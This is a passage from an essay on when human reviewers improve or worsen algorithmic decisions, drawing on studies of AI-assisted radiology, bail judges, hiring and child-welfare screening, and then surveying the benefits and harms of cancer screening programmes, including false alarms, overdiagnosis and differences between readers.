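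Participants used a chatbot as they liked and then submitted their own work, so the study did not test a review gate. It is unclear from the grades whether they spoiled good drafts, asked for the wrong thing or never requested a full draft. They had a reason to aim high, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. They may also have used better models to save time rather than to improve their work, since each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Even so, the result is a warning about gates that let reviewers rewrite what they don't like, because a person whose own work scores 3.5 will probably replace work that scores 6 with something worse.

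### People and AI compared with the better of the two

Merali's result fits a broader pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to keep a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI up to date. By October 2026 the meta-analysis covered 420 papers. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

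An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, published in 2024, found a loss of 0.23 across 106 experiments with mostly older kinds of AI. The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), when people were better, people and AI together beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, they fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI, adds that the losses came in decision tasks, that content creation showed gains, and that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. The 2026 figures suggest that the problem has not faded, though the lack of an overall effect in those experiments might have meant that it was fading.

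A gate should be compared with the AI alone, so the 2024 figure for tasks where the AI was better is closest to the case of a weak reviewer. That figure doesn't measure gates directly, because most of these experiments gave people advice or a tool and let them decide what to do with it. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and using the better of two noisy scores as the benchmark sets the benchmark slightly too high. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

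A study of radiologists helps explain why a person and a good AI can do worse together than the AI alone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged each reading against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI, a model from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' readings towards the AI's but did not improve them on average. The readings improved when the AI was confident that a problem was absent and got worse when it was unsure.

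Agarwal and colleagues find that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A reviewer who looks at the same evidence as the AI will often find the same cases hard, so a is low when a good replacement would be most useful. But the clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' readings. The researchers calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI could sometimes work better with a person if it relies on information that the person doesn't already have.

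### Judges who overrule a risk score

American courts provide some of the best evidence on real overrides, although the software is simpler and older than current AI. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant on factors such as age and criminal record, then recommended release or detention before trial. Judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

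A judge may overrule the algorithm because they have a different view of who is risky, or because they prefer to release more or fewer people. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again had the algorithm chosen which 80% to release. In signal detection terms, this removes differences in threshold and compares only the ability to tell cases apart.

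On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as the other judges but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often as the others did, so a court could not have identified them from their override rates.

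Results from one court may not hold in another. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges and AI, including the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. The score's own recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' decisions and called for cash bail too often. When an algorithm makes more mistakes than the people reviewing it, letting them overrule it does little harm and may help.

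### Outcomes that nobody sees

The effect of overrides is hard to measure because the outcomes are visible for only some cases. For example, a court can find out whether a defendant would turn up for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Review gates have the same problem because nobody uses the rejected answers.

The obvious remedy, assuming that rejected cases would have turned out like accepted cases with the same score, gives too little credit to a reviewer who knows something the score leaves out. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers the same confidence score, and 100 of them are failures. A reviewer rejects 200 answers, including 60 of the failures. That leaves 40 failures among the 800 accepted answers, or 5%. An analyst who applies that 5% to the rejected answers will conclude that the reviewer caught 10 failures rather than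 60.

Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released almost everyone with a low score, so their cases show how such defendants behave when few are detained. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if the court released all of them. Without this estimate, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that every detained defendant would have misbehaved or that none would have.

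Reviewers may also have aims that the outcome data don't measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a sentencing judge considers punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime, so a sentence that looks like a bad prediction may not be one. Bail is easier to study because the law in these courts tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. A supervisor reviewing benefits advice might reject an accurate answer because it would frighten a vulnerable client, and an analyst who checks only accuracy would count that as a false rejection.

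### Hiring managers

The replacement is easier to see in hiring, because a manager who passes over a recommended applicant hires somebody else. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could still choose whom they liked, and the researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. High turnover was expensive for these firms, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed.

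Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter. Among 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays about 6% to 7% shorter, after allowing for differences in the available applicants. There was no sign that the exceptions made up for this by producing more work per hour.

Hoffman and colleagues also compared the exceptions with applicants whom the same managers had passed over but hired in a later month, which reveals some of the outcomes that selective labels usually hide. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could easily be chance. The data don't include job offers, so if a green applicant turned one down, the manager's second choice would look like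 an exception. The results held up when the researchers used only hiring rounds with plenty of green applicants, which makes this explanation less likely. The jobs were also simple, and managers may judge people better when the work is more complex.

### Information the AI lacks

A person can still have good reason to overrule an algorithm if they have private information, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm doesn't use. For example, a volunteer might know from talking to a client that her partner has just moved in, when the question typed into the AI didn't mention it. Suppose a fact of this kind is 40 times as common when the AI's answer is wrong as when it is right. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, learning the fact raises the chance that this answer is wrong to 68%. Reading the answer for signs of a mistake will rarely provide such strong evidence. Knowing about the partner also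 helps the volunteer write a better replacement.

Hoffman and colleagues use a model to show why the number of overrides is a poor measure of quality. Managers make more exceptions when they have better private information, but also when they are more biased or mistaken, and only the results can distinguish these causes. In these firms, the managers who made the most exceptions had worse hires, when they should have had the best ones if they made exceptions purely because they knew more.

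The bail judges had private information too, mainly in the written report on each defendant. It made most of them less accurate, because they could not tell which parts mattered. The better judges seem to have picked out the useful parts. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also too ready to detain people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of risk. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in results.

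The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports to investigate with the help of a computer-generated risk score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were more likely to overrule the score when it was wrong. According to another version of the paper, a software glitch had misestimated some of the scores, which let the researchers compare workers' decisions with both the displayed score and the correct one. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary says that the decisions followed the correct score more closely. When a score was too low, workers apparently used other information to send the case for investigation anyway.

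This shows that H was greater than F, meaning the workers could tell wrong scores from right ones better than chance. Most of the bail judges could not do this with their overrides. It doesn't show that the workers' overrides did more good than harm, because that also depends on how rare the wrong scores were. Scores spoiled by a software fault may also be easier to catch than a working system's ordinary mistakes, since they can conflict with facts the worker can see.

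Experience may matter here too. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. This doesn't prove that the senior workers were more accurate, but if people learn to spot bad scores by making decisions without them, an agency with high staff turnover could gradually lose the reviewers whose overrides are useful. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle. For middling scores, then, the decision was close to what the workers would have made without the algorithm.

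## How medical screening harms people who are well

Medical screening tests people without symptoms for early signs of a disease. Its effects are easier to measure than those of detaining defendants, because a court seldom finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Researchers have invited hundreds of thousands of people chosen at random to be screened, left similar numbers uninvited, and counted deaths in both groups for up to 23 years. No other method of looking for a rare fault among mostly sound cases has such good evidence on both benefit and harm. In British breast screening, the fault is rare enough that only about one in a hundred women who attend turns out to have cancer.

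### One year of breast screening in Wales

Wales invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every three years. If the image shows something suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for more mammograms, an examination and an ultrasound scan. If doubt remains, staff take a tissue sample, nearly always with a needle but occasionally in an operation. Public Health Wales' *Breast Test Wales Annual Statistical Report 2023-24* (2026) gives the number of women at each step.

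| Step | Women | Per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram | 133,339 | 1,000 |
| Recall for assessment | 4,816 | 36 |
| Needle biopsy | 2,351 | 18 |
| Open surgical biopsy | 41 | 0.3 |
| Cancer found | 1,303 | 9.8 |

About 27% of the recalled women had cancer. The other 3,513 had no cancer that the clinics could find, and at least 1,048 women had a needle biopsy that found none. The clinics recalled only about 2.7% of women without cancer, but most recalls were still false alarms because these women outnumber women with cancer by about a hundred to one. Recalls were less accurate at a woman's first screening, when the clinic has no earlier images for comparison. Clinics recalled 5.0% of women at first screenings, and 17% of those recalled had cancer, compared with 3.1% and 30% at later screenings.

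England's programme is much larger but finds cancer at a similar rate. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) reports 19,291 cancers among 2.15 million women in 2024–25, or 9.0 per thousand.

Finding a cancer early doesn't always prevent a death, because many of the women diagnosed would have recovered if treated later, after noticing a lump, and some will die despite early treatment. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* cites a European estimate that screening 1,000 women every two years from about 50 to 69 prevents seven to nine deaths from breast cancer. That takes about ten mammograms per woman, so each thousand mammograms prevent slightly less than one death. At the same rate, a year of screening in Wales would prevent 90 to 120 deaths. This is only a rough guide, because Welsh women attend every three years and treatment has changed since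 the estimate appeared in 2012.

### Benefits and harms over a lifetime

In *Collaborative Modeling to Compare Different Breast Cancer Screening Strategies*, Trentham-Dietz, Chapman and colleagues used six computer models to estimate lifetime outcomes for 1,000 American women under different screening plans. The table gives the middle estimate for each outcome, with the range across models where it is wide. All the plans use tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays taken from several angles, and the estimates assume that women attend every appointment.

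| Plan | Mammograms | Deaths prevented | False-positive recalls | Benign biopsies | Overdiagnosed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every two years, 50–74 | 11,208 | 6.7 (5.1–9.2) | 873 | 136 | 12 (4–33) |
| Every two years, 40–74 | 16,116 | 8.2 (6.1–10.6) | 1,376 | 201 | 14 (4–37) |
| Every year, 40–74 | 31,273 | 10.3 (8.5–13.1) | 2,096 | 288 | 21 (5–48) |

Screening for breast cancer every two years from age 50 to 74 reduces deaths from the disease by about a quarter, and each death prevented adds roughly 18 years of life. The benefit is larger for women at higher risk. For Black women, who are more likely to die of breast cancer, the same schedule prevents 9.2 deaths per thousand.

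More intensive screening prevents more deaths, but with more false alarms for each additional death prevented. The plan that starts at age 50 produces about 130 false-positive recalls per death prevented. By the models' estimate, starting at 40 prevents another 1.3 deaths and adds 503 false-positive recalls, or nearly 390 per extra death prevented. Screening every year instead of every two years from age 40 adds about 340 per extra death prevented. Whether the extra screening is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms a woman would accept to avoid one death, an exchange rate like the one in decision curve analysis.

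Countries differ on when to start breast cancer screening. Trentham-Dietz and colleagues did their work for the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), which advises American doctors. Its *Breast Cancer* guideline recommends a mammogram every two years from 40 to 74, on the grounds that annual screening has a worse balance of benefits and harms. Britain starts screening women at about 50. A British trial tested an earlier start by recruiting 160,000 women aged 39 to 41 and offering about a third of them annual mammograms until they joined the national programme. According to AuntMinnie's *Earlier breast screening shows mortality benefit*, women in the early-screening group had a 25% lower risk of dying of breast cancer at ten years, but the difference disappeared at later follow-ups.

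A much larger trial may help settle the best ages for breast screening. The University of Oxford's AgeX trial entered more than four million women between 2009 and 2020 and offered about half of them one extra screening. Its first report on deaths will cover follow-up to December 2026.

### False alarms and the tests that follow

A small chance of a false alarm adds up over repeated tests. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analysed nearly three million mammograms from 903,495 American women. With tomosynthesis every two years, 8.5% of mammograms led to a false-positive recall. If that chance were the same and independent each time, 36% of women would have at least one false alarm in five screenings over ten years. Ho and colleagues used a more careful model and estimated 35.7%.

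| At least one in ten years, with tomosynthesis | Every two years | Every year |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive recall | 36% | 50% |
| False-positive advice to return within months | 10% | 17% |
| False-positive advice to have a biopsy | 7% | 11% |

These figures leave out first mammograms, which produce more false alarms. The risk of a false alarm also varies between women. Among women in their forties with extremely dense breasts, about two-thirds would have a false-positive recall in ten years of annual screening.

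In Wales the risk is much lower. If false alarms are independent and occur at the 2023–24 rates, about one woman in ten would have a false-positive recall in her first four screenings, which span nine years. American radiologists recall women more readily and screen them more often. Ho and colleagues cite a recall rate of 12% for American digital mammography, with cancer in only 4.4% of those recalled. Part of the difference arises because women who are screened often, or from a young age, have fewer new cancers to find at each visit.

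A false alarm can lead to a series of further tests, each with its own harms. Biopsies can cause pain, infection and scarring. Ho and colleagues point out that some women avoid an immediate biopsy by returning for another scan about six months later, but then wait much longer for an answer. They may also have to pay for the tests and take time off work.

Ho and colleagues describe the distress as real but possibly short-lived. But a Danish study by John Brodersen and Volkert Siersma, *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography* (2013), found that three years after doctors had ruled out cancer, women with false alarms still reported more negative effects, such as anxiety and poor sleep, than women with normal mammograms. Even so, some people would gladly accept weeks of worry for a small chance of avoiding death from cancer.

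In lung cancer screening, the number of false alarms depends heavily on the rule for following up a suspicious result. The American National Lung Screening Trial, which published its main results in 2011, gave heavy smokers and former heavy smokers three annual screenings. Half of its 53,454 participants had low-dose computed tomography (CT), a detailed three-dimensional X-ray, and the rest had ordinary chest X-rays. Deaths from lung cancer were 20% lower in the CT group. But 24% of CT scans were positive, and 96% of these were false alarms, mostly from small harmless lumps. Six people in the CT group who did not have lung cancer died within 60 days of an invasive follow-up procedure, although the procedure may not have been the cause.

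In the later Dutch–Belgian NELSON trial, radiologists measured the volume of each lump and, if the result was uncertain, scanned the person again after a few months to see whether it had grown. Only about 2% of scans led to a referral for suspected cancer, and after ten years deaths from lung cancer among men were still 24% lower than without screening. NELSON shows that lung screening can save lives with far fewer false alarms, but the follow-up rule cannot explain the whole difference between the two trials, because they also differed in other ways, such as who took part and what the control group received.

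### Cancers that would never have caused harm

In overdiagnosis, unlike a false alarm, the person really has cancer, or an abnormality that meets the definition of cancer, but it would never have caused symptoms or death. It may grow too slowly to cause harm, stop growing or disappear. It may also be a dangerous cancer in someone who will die of something else first.

Doctors usually can't tell which patients they have overdiagnosed, so they offer treatment to nearly everyone they diagnose. A person with a false alarm eventually learns that nothing is wrong, but someone with an overdiagnosed cancer may have surgery, radiotherapy or drugs and then be grateful to screening for saving their life when it didn't. *Your guide to NHS breast screening* (2025), the leaflet for women in England, calls overdiagnosis and the unnecessary treatment that follows the main risk of screening.

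**Thyroid cancer in South Korea.** In 1999 the South Korean government began offering screening for several common cancers. Thyroid cancer was not one of them, but many clinics added a thyroid ultrasound for a small fee. *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (2014), by Hyeong Sik Ahn, Hyun Jung Kim and Gilbert Welch, reports that by 2011 doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at 15 times the 1993 rate, but the death rate had barely changed.

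Nearly all the patients had surgery to remove some or all of the thyroid. Anyone who loses the whole gland needs replacement hormones for life. About 11% of surgical patients developed a shortage of the hormone that controls calcium, and 2% had paralysed vocal cords. After doctors and newspapers drew attention to the problem in 2014, thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year.

**Neuroblastoma in infants.** Neuroblastoma is a childhood cancer that often releases substances into the urine, where a cheap test can detect them. Japan began testing infants nationally in the mid-1980s. The programme found many tumours, and nearly all the affected infants survived. But many neuroblastomas in babies disappear without treatment, and the deadly kind usually develops later. Researchers in Germany screened about 1.5 million children at around one year of age and compared them with children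 in regions without screening. They reported in 2002 that advanced disease was about equally common in both groups, and so were deaths, at 1.3 and 1.2 per 100,000 children. A Canadian study had a similar result, and Japan stopped its programme soon afterwards. (A later Japanese study did find fewer deaths among screened children, but it compared children born in different periods.)

Experts disagree much more about how often breast cancer is overdiagnosed, with estimates ranging from 0% to 54% (Xiang and Shah, 2022, *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates not as high as estimated previously*).

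*A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme* (Blyuss, Dibden and colleagues, 2022) compared the screening histories of 57,493 English women with breast cancer and 105,653 without it. It produced a low estimate, that about 3.7% of cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed (Allegretto, *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*). A model of screening in the United States by Marc Ryser and colleagues puts the share at about 15% for women screened every two years from 50 to 74 (I.M. Matters, *Breast cancer overdiagnosis may not happen as frequently as previously thought*, 2022). In that model, 6.1% of the cancers would never have progressed, and 9.3% would have progressed in women who died of something else first (Healio, *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rate not as alarmingly high as reported*, 2022). The 6.1% figure is very uncertain,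 with a range of 0.2% to 20.1%.

For the 1,303 cancers found in Wales in a single year, these two estimates imply about 48 or 195 overdiagnosed women. *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark* (Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche, 2009) found 35% more breast cancer among women aged 50 to 69 in areas with screening than in areas without it, before adjusting for other differences.

Much of the disagreement about overdiagnosis is over how to measure it. Screening brings some diagnoses forward by years, so a screened group will have more diagnosed cancers at first even if none are overdiagnosed. The unscreened group catches up as symptoms appear. Researchers who stop counting before then will mistake early diagnoses for overdiagnosis. Others assume that cancers take a very long time to cause symptoms, which can lead them to attribute a real excess to early diagnosis.

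Percentages may also refer to different totals. Suppose a group of women would be diagnosed with 90 breast cancers in their lifetimes without screening and 100 with it, and that screening finds 50 of the 100. The ten extra cancers are 20% of those found by screening, 10% of all cancers diagnosed, or an 11% increase over the number diagnosed without screening.

A British expert panel estimated overdiagnosis from breast screening using three trials in which the control group was not screened at the end. It considered estimates from observational studies unreliable. AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening* reports the panel's conclusion that slightly more than 1% of women invited from about age 50 would have an overdiagnosed cancer in the next 20 years. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* gives a ratio of 1.25 overdiagnosed women for each death prevented.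 It also describes a Danish report with a much better ratio, two to three deaths prevented for each overdiagnosed invasive cancer.

The harm from treating overdiagnosed cancers is also hard to measure because nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed. In *Use of Mastectomy for Overdiagnosed Breast Cancer in the United States*, Harding, Pompei and colleagues (2019) could only set lower and upper limits on how many of these patients have a mastectomy. They assumed that the overdiagnosed patients were those least likely to have one for the lower limit, and those most likely for the upper limit.

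### Prostate cancer trials

Doctors can screen men for prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate releases into the blood. Cancer can raise PSA levels, but so can infection or the harmless enlargement of the prostate common in older men. Many prostate cancers grow so slowly that the man dies of something else, but treating them can cause incontinence and impotence.

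*European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and Mansson, 2025) reports the final analysis of a trial that began in 1993 and ran in eight countries. According to Dr. Catalona's *Twenty-Three-Year Follow-Up on European Randomized Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (2026), screening reduced deaths from prostate cancer by 13% over a median of 23 years. It prevented one death for every 456 men invited, and for each death prevented, about 12 more men received a prostate cancer diagnosis they would not otherwise have had by that time.

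The balance of benefit and harm improved as the trial went on. *Variation in harms and benefits of prostate‐specific antigen screening for prostate cancer* reports earlier results of one death prevented for every 742 men invited and 26 diagnosed at 13 years, and one for every 570 invited and 18 diagnosed at 16 years. Prostate cancer often takes decades to kill, so the benefit arrives slowly, but the side effects of treatment begin at once. A man of 55 may therefore reasonably accept screening that a man of 75 would decline.

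The British CAP trial tested a single invitation to have a PSA test and found no significant effect on deaths from prostate cancer at ten years. Martin, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Prostate-specific antigen screening and 15-year prostate cancer mortality*, found a small effect at 15 years. By then, 0.69% of men in the invited group had died of prostate cancer, compared with 0.78% in the other group, which is about one death prevented for every 1,100 men invited.

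CAP probably understates how much a test helps the men who have it, because 60% of the invited men were not screened while 10–15% of the other group were, according to *Multi-marker risk-based screening for prostate cancer*. The American trial PLCO found no significant difference in deaths, but *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era* reports that more than 80% of the men in PLCO's control group had PSA tests outside the trial. The most favourable long-term result comes from Göteborg in Sweden, where repeated screening reduced deaths from prostate cancer by about 30% over 22 years, preventing one death for every 217 men invited and nine diagnosed.

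These trials give good reason to think that PSA screening prevents some deaths, but they also show why its value is still disputed. Universimed quotes the European researchers' conclusion that the risks of overdiagnosis and unnecessary interventions "remain considerable". Doctors can now reduce those risks by using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to decide who needs a biopsy, and by monitoring low-grade cancers instead of treating them immediately. Most of the men in the European trial had their tests before these changes, so the balance of benefit and harm may be better today than the trial suggests.

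### Why survival figures mislead

Neither the number of cancers a screening programme finds nor how long its patients live after diagnosis shows that it prevents deaths. People often defend screening programmes with these two measures, and South Korea's thyroid scans did extremely well by both.

Lead-time bias arises because survival is counted from diagnosis. Suppose a man's cancer would cause symptoms at 72 and kill him at 75. Without screening, he survives for three years after diagnosis. If screening finds the cancer at 66 and treatment doesn't help, he still dies at 75, but his survival is counted as nine years. In a group of men like him, five-year survival would rise from 0% to 100% even though no one lived longer.

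Length bias arises because screening is better at finding slow-growing cancers. Suppose fast and slow cancers are equally common, but fast ones cause symptoms one year after becoming detectable and slow ones after four years. At any time, people will have four times as many detectable slow cancers as fast ones, so a single round of screening will find mostly slow ones. Patients diagnosed by screening will then live longer than patients diagnosed from symptoms, even if finding the cancer early makes no difference.

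Overdiagnosis is the extreme case. If 50 of 100 patients with a dangerous cancer survive for five years, the survival rate is 50%. Add 100 people with overdiagnosed cancers, all of whom survive, and the rate rises to 75%. The same 50 patients have died, and another 100 people have had treatment they didn't need.

People who choose to attend screening also tend to differ from those who don't, for example by being healthier or more careful about their health. A trial in Quebec shows how much this can matter. *Multi-marker risk-based screening for prostate cancer* reports that its main analysis, published in 2004, compared men according to whether they had actually been screened, and found 62% fewer prostate cancer deaths among the screened men. When researchers compared everyone according to the group to which the trial had randomly assigned them, there was no significant difference. (So few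 men followed their assignment that this second result doesn't show that screening failed.)

A good trial avoids these problems by assigning people at random, counting deaths from the date of assignment, and comparing the whole of each group, including people who never attended screening. Early diagnosis alone cannot change that comparison. But such a trial needs very many people and often takes more than a decade.

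### The criteria for starting a programme

In 1968 the World Health Organization published *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* by Max Wilson, a British health official, and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist. It set out ten principles, which in shortened form are:

1. The disease is an important health problem.
2. Doctors have an accepted treatment for it.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
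4. The disease has a recognisable early stage.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. People find the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the disease develops from its early stage.
8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat.
9. The cost of finding cases, including diagnosis and treatment, is reasonable compared with other medical spending.
10. Screening continues over time and is not a single campaign.

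Only one of the ten screening principles is about the quality of the test. The others concern the disease, what doctors can do about it, and whether the health service can cope with the results. Screening for infant neuroblastoma used a cheap and acceptable test but failed the seventh principle, because doctors did not know how many of the tumours would disappear without treatment. Thyroid screening in South Korea had the same problem, and it also failed the eighth principle because clinics had no agreed policy for leaving small cancers alone.

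The 1968 list does not explicitly require a trial showing fewer deaths or a comparison of benefits with harms, but later versions do. *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the Genomic Age*, published by Anne Andermann and colleagues in 2008, combines newer proposals and calls for scientific evidence that a programme works, informed choice for those invited, and overall benefits that outweigh the harms. The UK National Screening Committee asks for evidence from high-quality randomised trials that screening reduces death or illness. The harms it lists to weigh against the benefit include false positives, overdiagnosis, overtreatment and false reassurance.

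### A blood test for many cancers

The Galleri blood test, made by the American company GRAIL, is a recent example of a promising test whose trial gave a disappointing main result. It looks for signs of many cancers in DNA fragments that tumours release into the blood. Some of these, such as pancreatic and ovarian cancer, are often diagnosed late and have no national screening programme in Britain.

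LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) describes a trial of more than 142,000 people in England aged 50 to 77. Half had the Galleri test each year for three rounds in addition to the usual screening, and the rest had only the usual screening. The researchers mainly aimed to reduce the number of diagnoses at stage III or IV, when cancer has usually spread, across 12 types of cancer chosen in advance. They found no reduction. The rate with the test was 1.03 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14).

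CLP's *Galleri multi cancer blood test reduces stage IV diagnoses* reports that diagnoses at stage IV, the most advanced stage, fell by 22% in the second round and 26% in the third. In a statement from NHS-Galleri, Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, acknowledged that the trial had missed its primary goal but pointed to the fall in stage IV cancers, which the researchers had specified in advance as a secondary goal.

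Since stage IV diagnoses fell while stages III and IV together did not, stage III diagnoses probably rose. The test may have found some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV, which could save lives if treatment works better at the earlier stage. If earlier treatment doesn't change when these patients die, they will only have known about their cancer for longer. Comparing stages at diagnosis cannot show whether earlier detection helped patients live longer, but comparing deaths in the two groups could.

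## Less expert readers in medicine, and what carries over to AI

How much harm a screening programme does depends partly on who reads the scans. Two countries can give similar women similar mammograms but recall very different numbers for further tests. Researchers have compared readers in different countries, new readers with experienced ones, and doctors with other staff. In most of these comparisons, the less expert readers found about as many cancers but raised more false alarms.

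### Recall rates in the United States and Europe

In 2003 Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues published a comparison of 5.5 million American and British mammograms. American radiologists recalled women about twice as often, according to *US doctors perform more than twice as many surgical biopsies to find* (2003), a summary from Smith-Bindman's university, UCSF. For women aged 50 to 54 having their first mammogram, CBS News' *Mammograms In U.S. And U.K.* gives recall rates of 14.4% in a large American programme and 7.6% in the British one. Radiologists in both countries found about six cancers per thousand mammograms.

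Similar detection rates don't prove similar catch rates, because one country may have had more cancers to find. To account for this, *Comparing sensitivity and specificity of screening mammography in the United States and Denmark* (Kemp Jacobsen, O'Meara and colleagues, 2015) also counted cancers found within a year of a clear mammogram. The table shows its results for first screenings at ages 50 to 69, with d′ and c calculated from the two rates.

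| Programme | Cancers caught (H) | False alarms (F) | d′ | c | Recalls per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91.8% | 16.8% | 2.4 | −0.2 | 18 |
| Copenhagen | 90.5% | 3.4% | 3.1 | +0.3 | 5 |
| Funen | 92.5% | 2.1% | 3.5 | +0.3 | 3 |

The Danish programmes caught about the same share of cancers as the American ones with far fewer false alarms, so they were better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, whatever the shape of the two curves. Raising the American threshold alone would not have closed the gap. With a d′ of 2.4, cutting American false alarms to Copenhagen's 3.4% would have reduced the catch rate to about 70%.

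The thresholds differed as well. If both curves have the same spread, the American threshold is best for somebody who thinks missing a cancer is about 160 times as bad as a false alarm. The Danish thresholds are best for somebody who thinks it is about 30 to 45 times as bad.

These values of d′ describe whole programmes, not individual readers. In Denmark two people read each mammogram independently and a senior radiologist settled disagreements, while most American clinics used one reader. American radiologists had to read only 960 mammograms every two years, while at least one of the two Danish readers read 5,000 or more a year. American women were also more likely to take hormones after the menopause, which can make breast tissue denser and cancers harder to see.

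David Dershaw, then president of the Society of Breast Imaging, told CBS News that the comparison with Britain understated an American advantage, which was that American screening detected more early, curable cancers. The Danish comparison gives his claim limited support. Ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, made up a larger share of the cancers found in the United States than in Denmark, but some of these cases would never become dangerous. Small invasive cancers made up a smaller share.

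The University of Wisconsin's *Fewer mammography recalls associated with higher rates of breast cancers found between screenings* describes an analysis of the British screening programme in which lower recall rates were associated with more cancers appearing between screenings. The researchers estimated that avoiding one such cancer would take 80 to 84 more recalls. We would expect this pattern if British readers have similar skill but different thresholds for recall.

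In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, 21 Dutch radiologists scored how likely each mammogram was to show cancer, which let the researchers work out the effect of other recall thresholds. The dataset had 40,829 screenings and a recall rate of 2.33%. The researchers found that changing the threshold would either lead to substantially more missed cancers or bring relatively little benefit.

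### Experience and the number of scans read

Experience seems to improve d′. Among 231 American radiologists who read 1.6 million mammograms between 1996 and 2005, those in their first year of practice recalled 33 women for each cancer they found. Those with three years' experience recalled 24, and those with 20 years' recalled 19. Among radiologists who had not done a fellowship (extra specialist training) in breast imaging, the odds of a false alarm fell by 11% to 15% a year over the first three years, with no detectable fall in the catch rate. Radiologists who had done a fellowship showed no such learning curve and met the desirable standards in their first year.

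Better training doesn't always mean fewer false alarms. In data on 205 American radiologists and about a million mammograms, those with a breast-imaging fellowship had more than twice the odds of catching a cancer when there was one, but they also raised more false alarms. Their overall accuracy was higher, so they seem to have had a higher d′ and a lower threshold.

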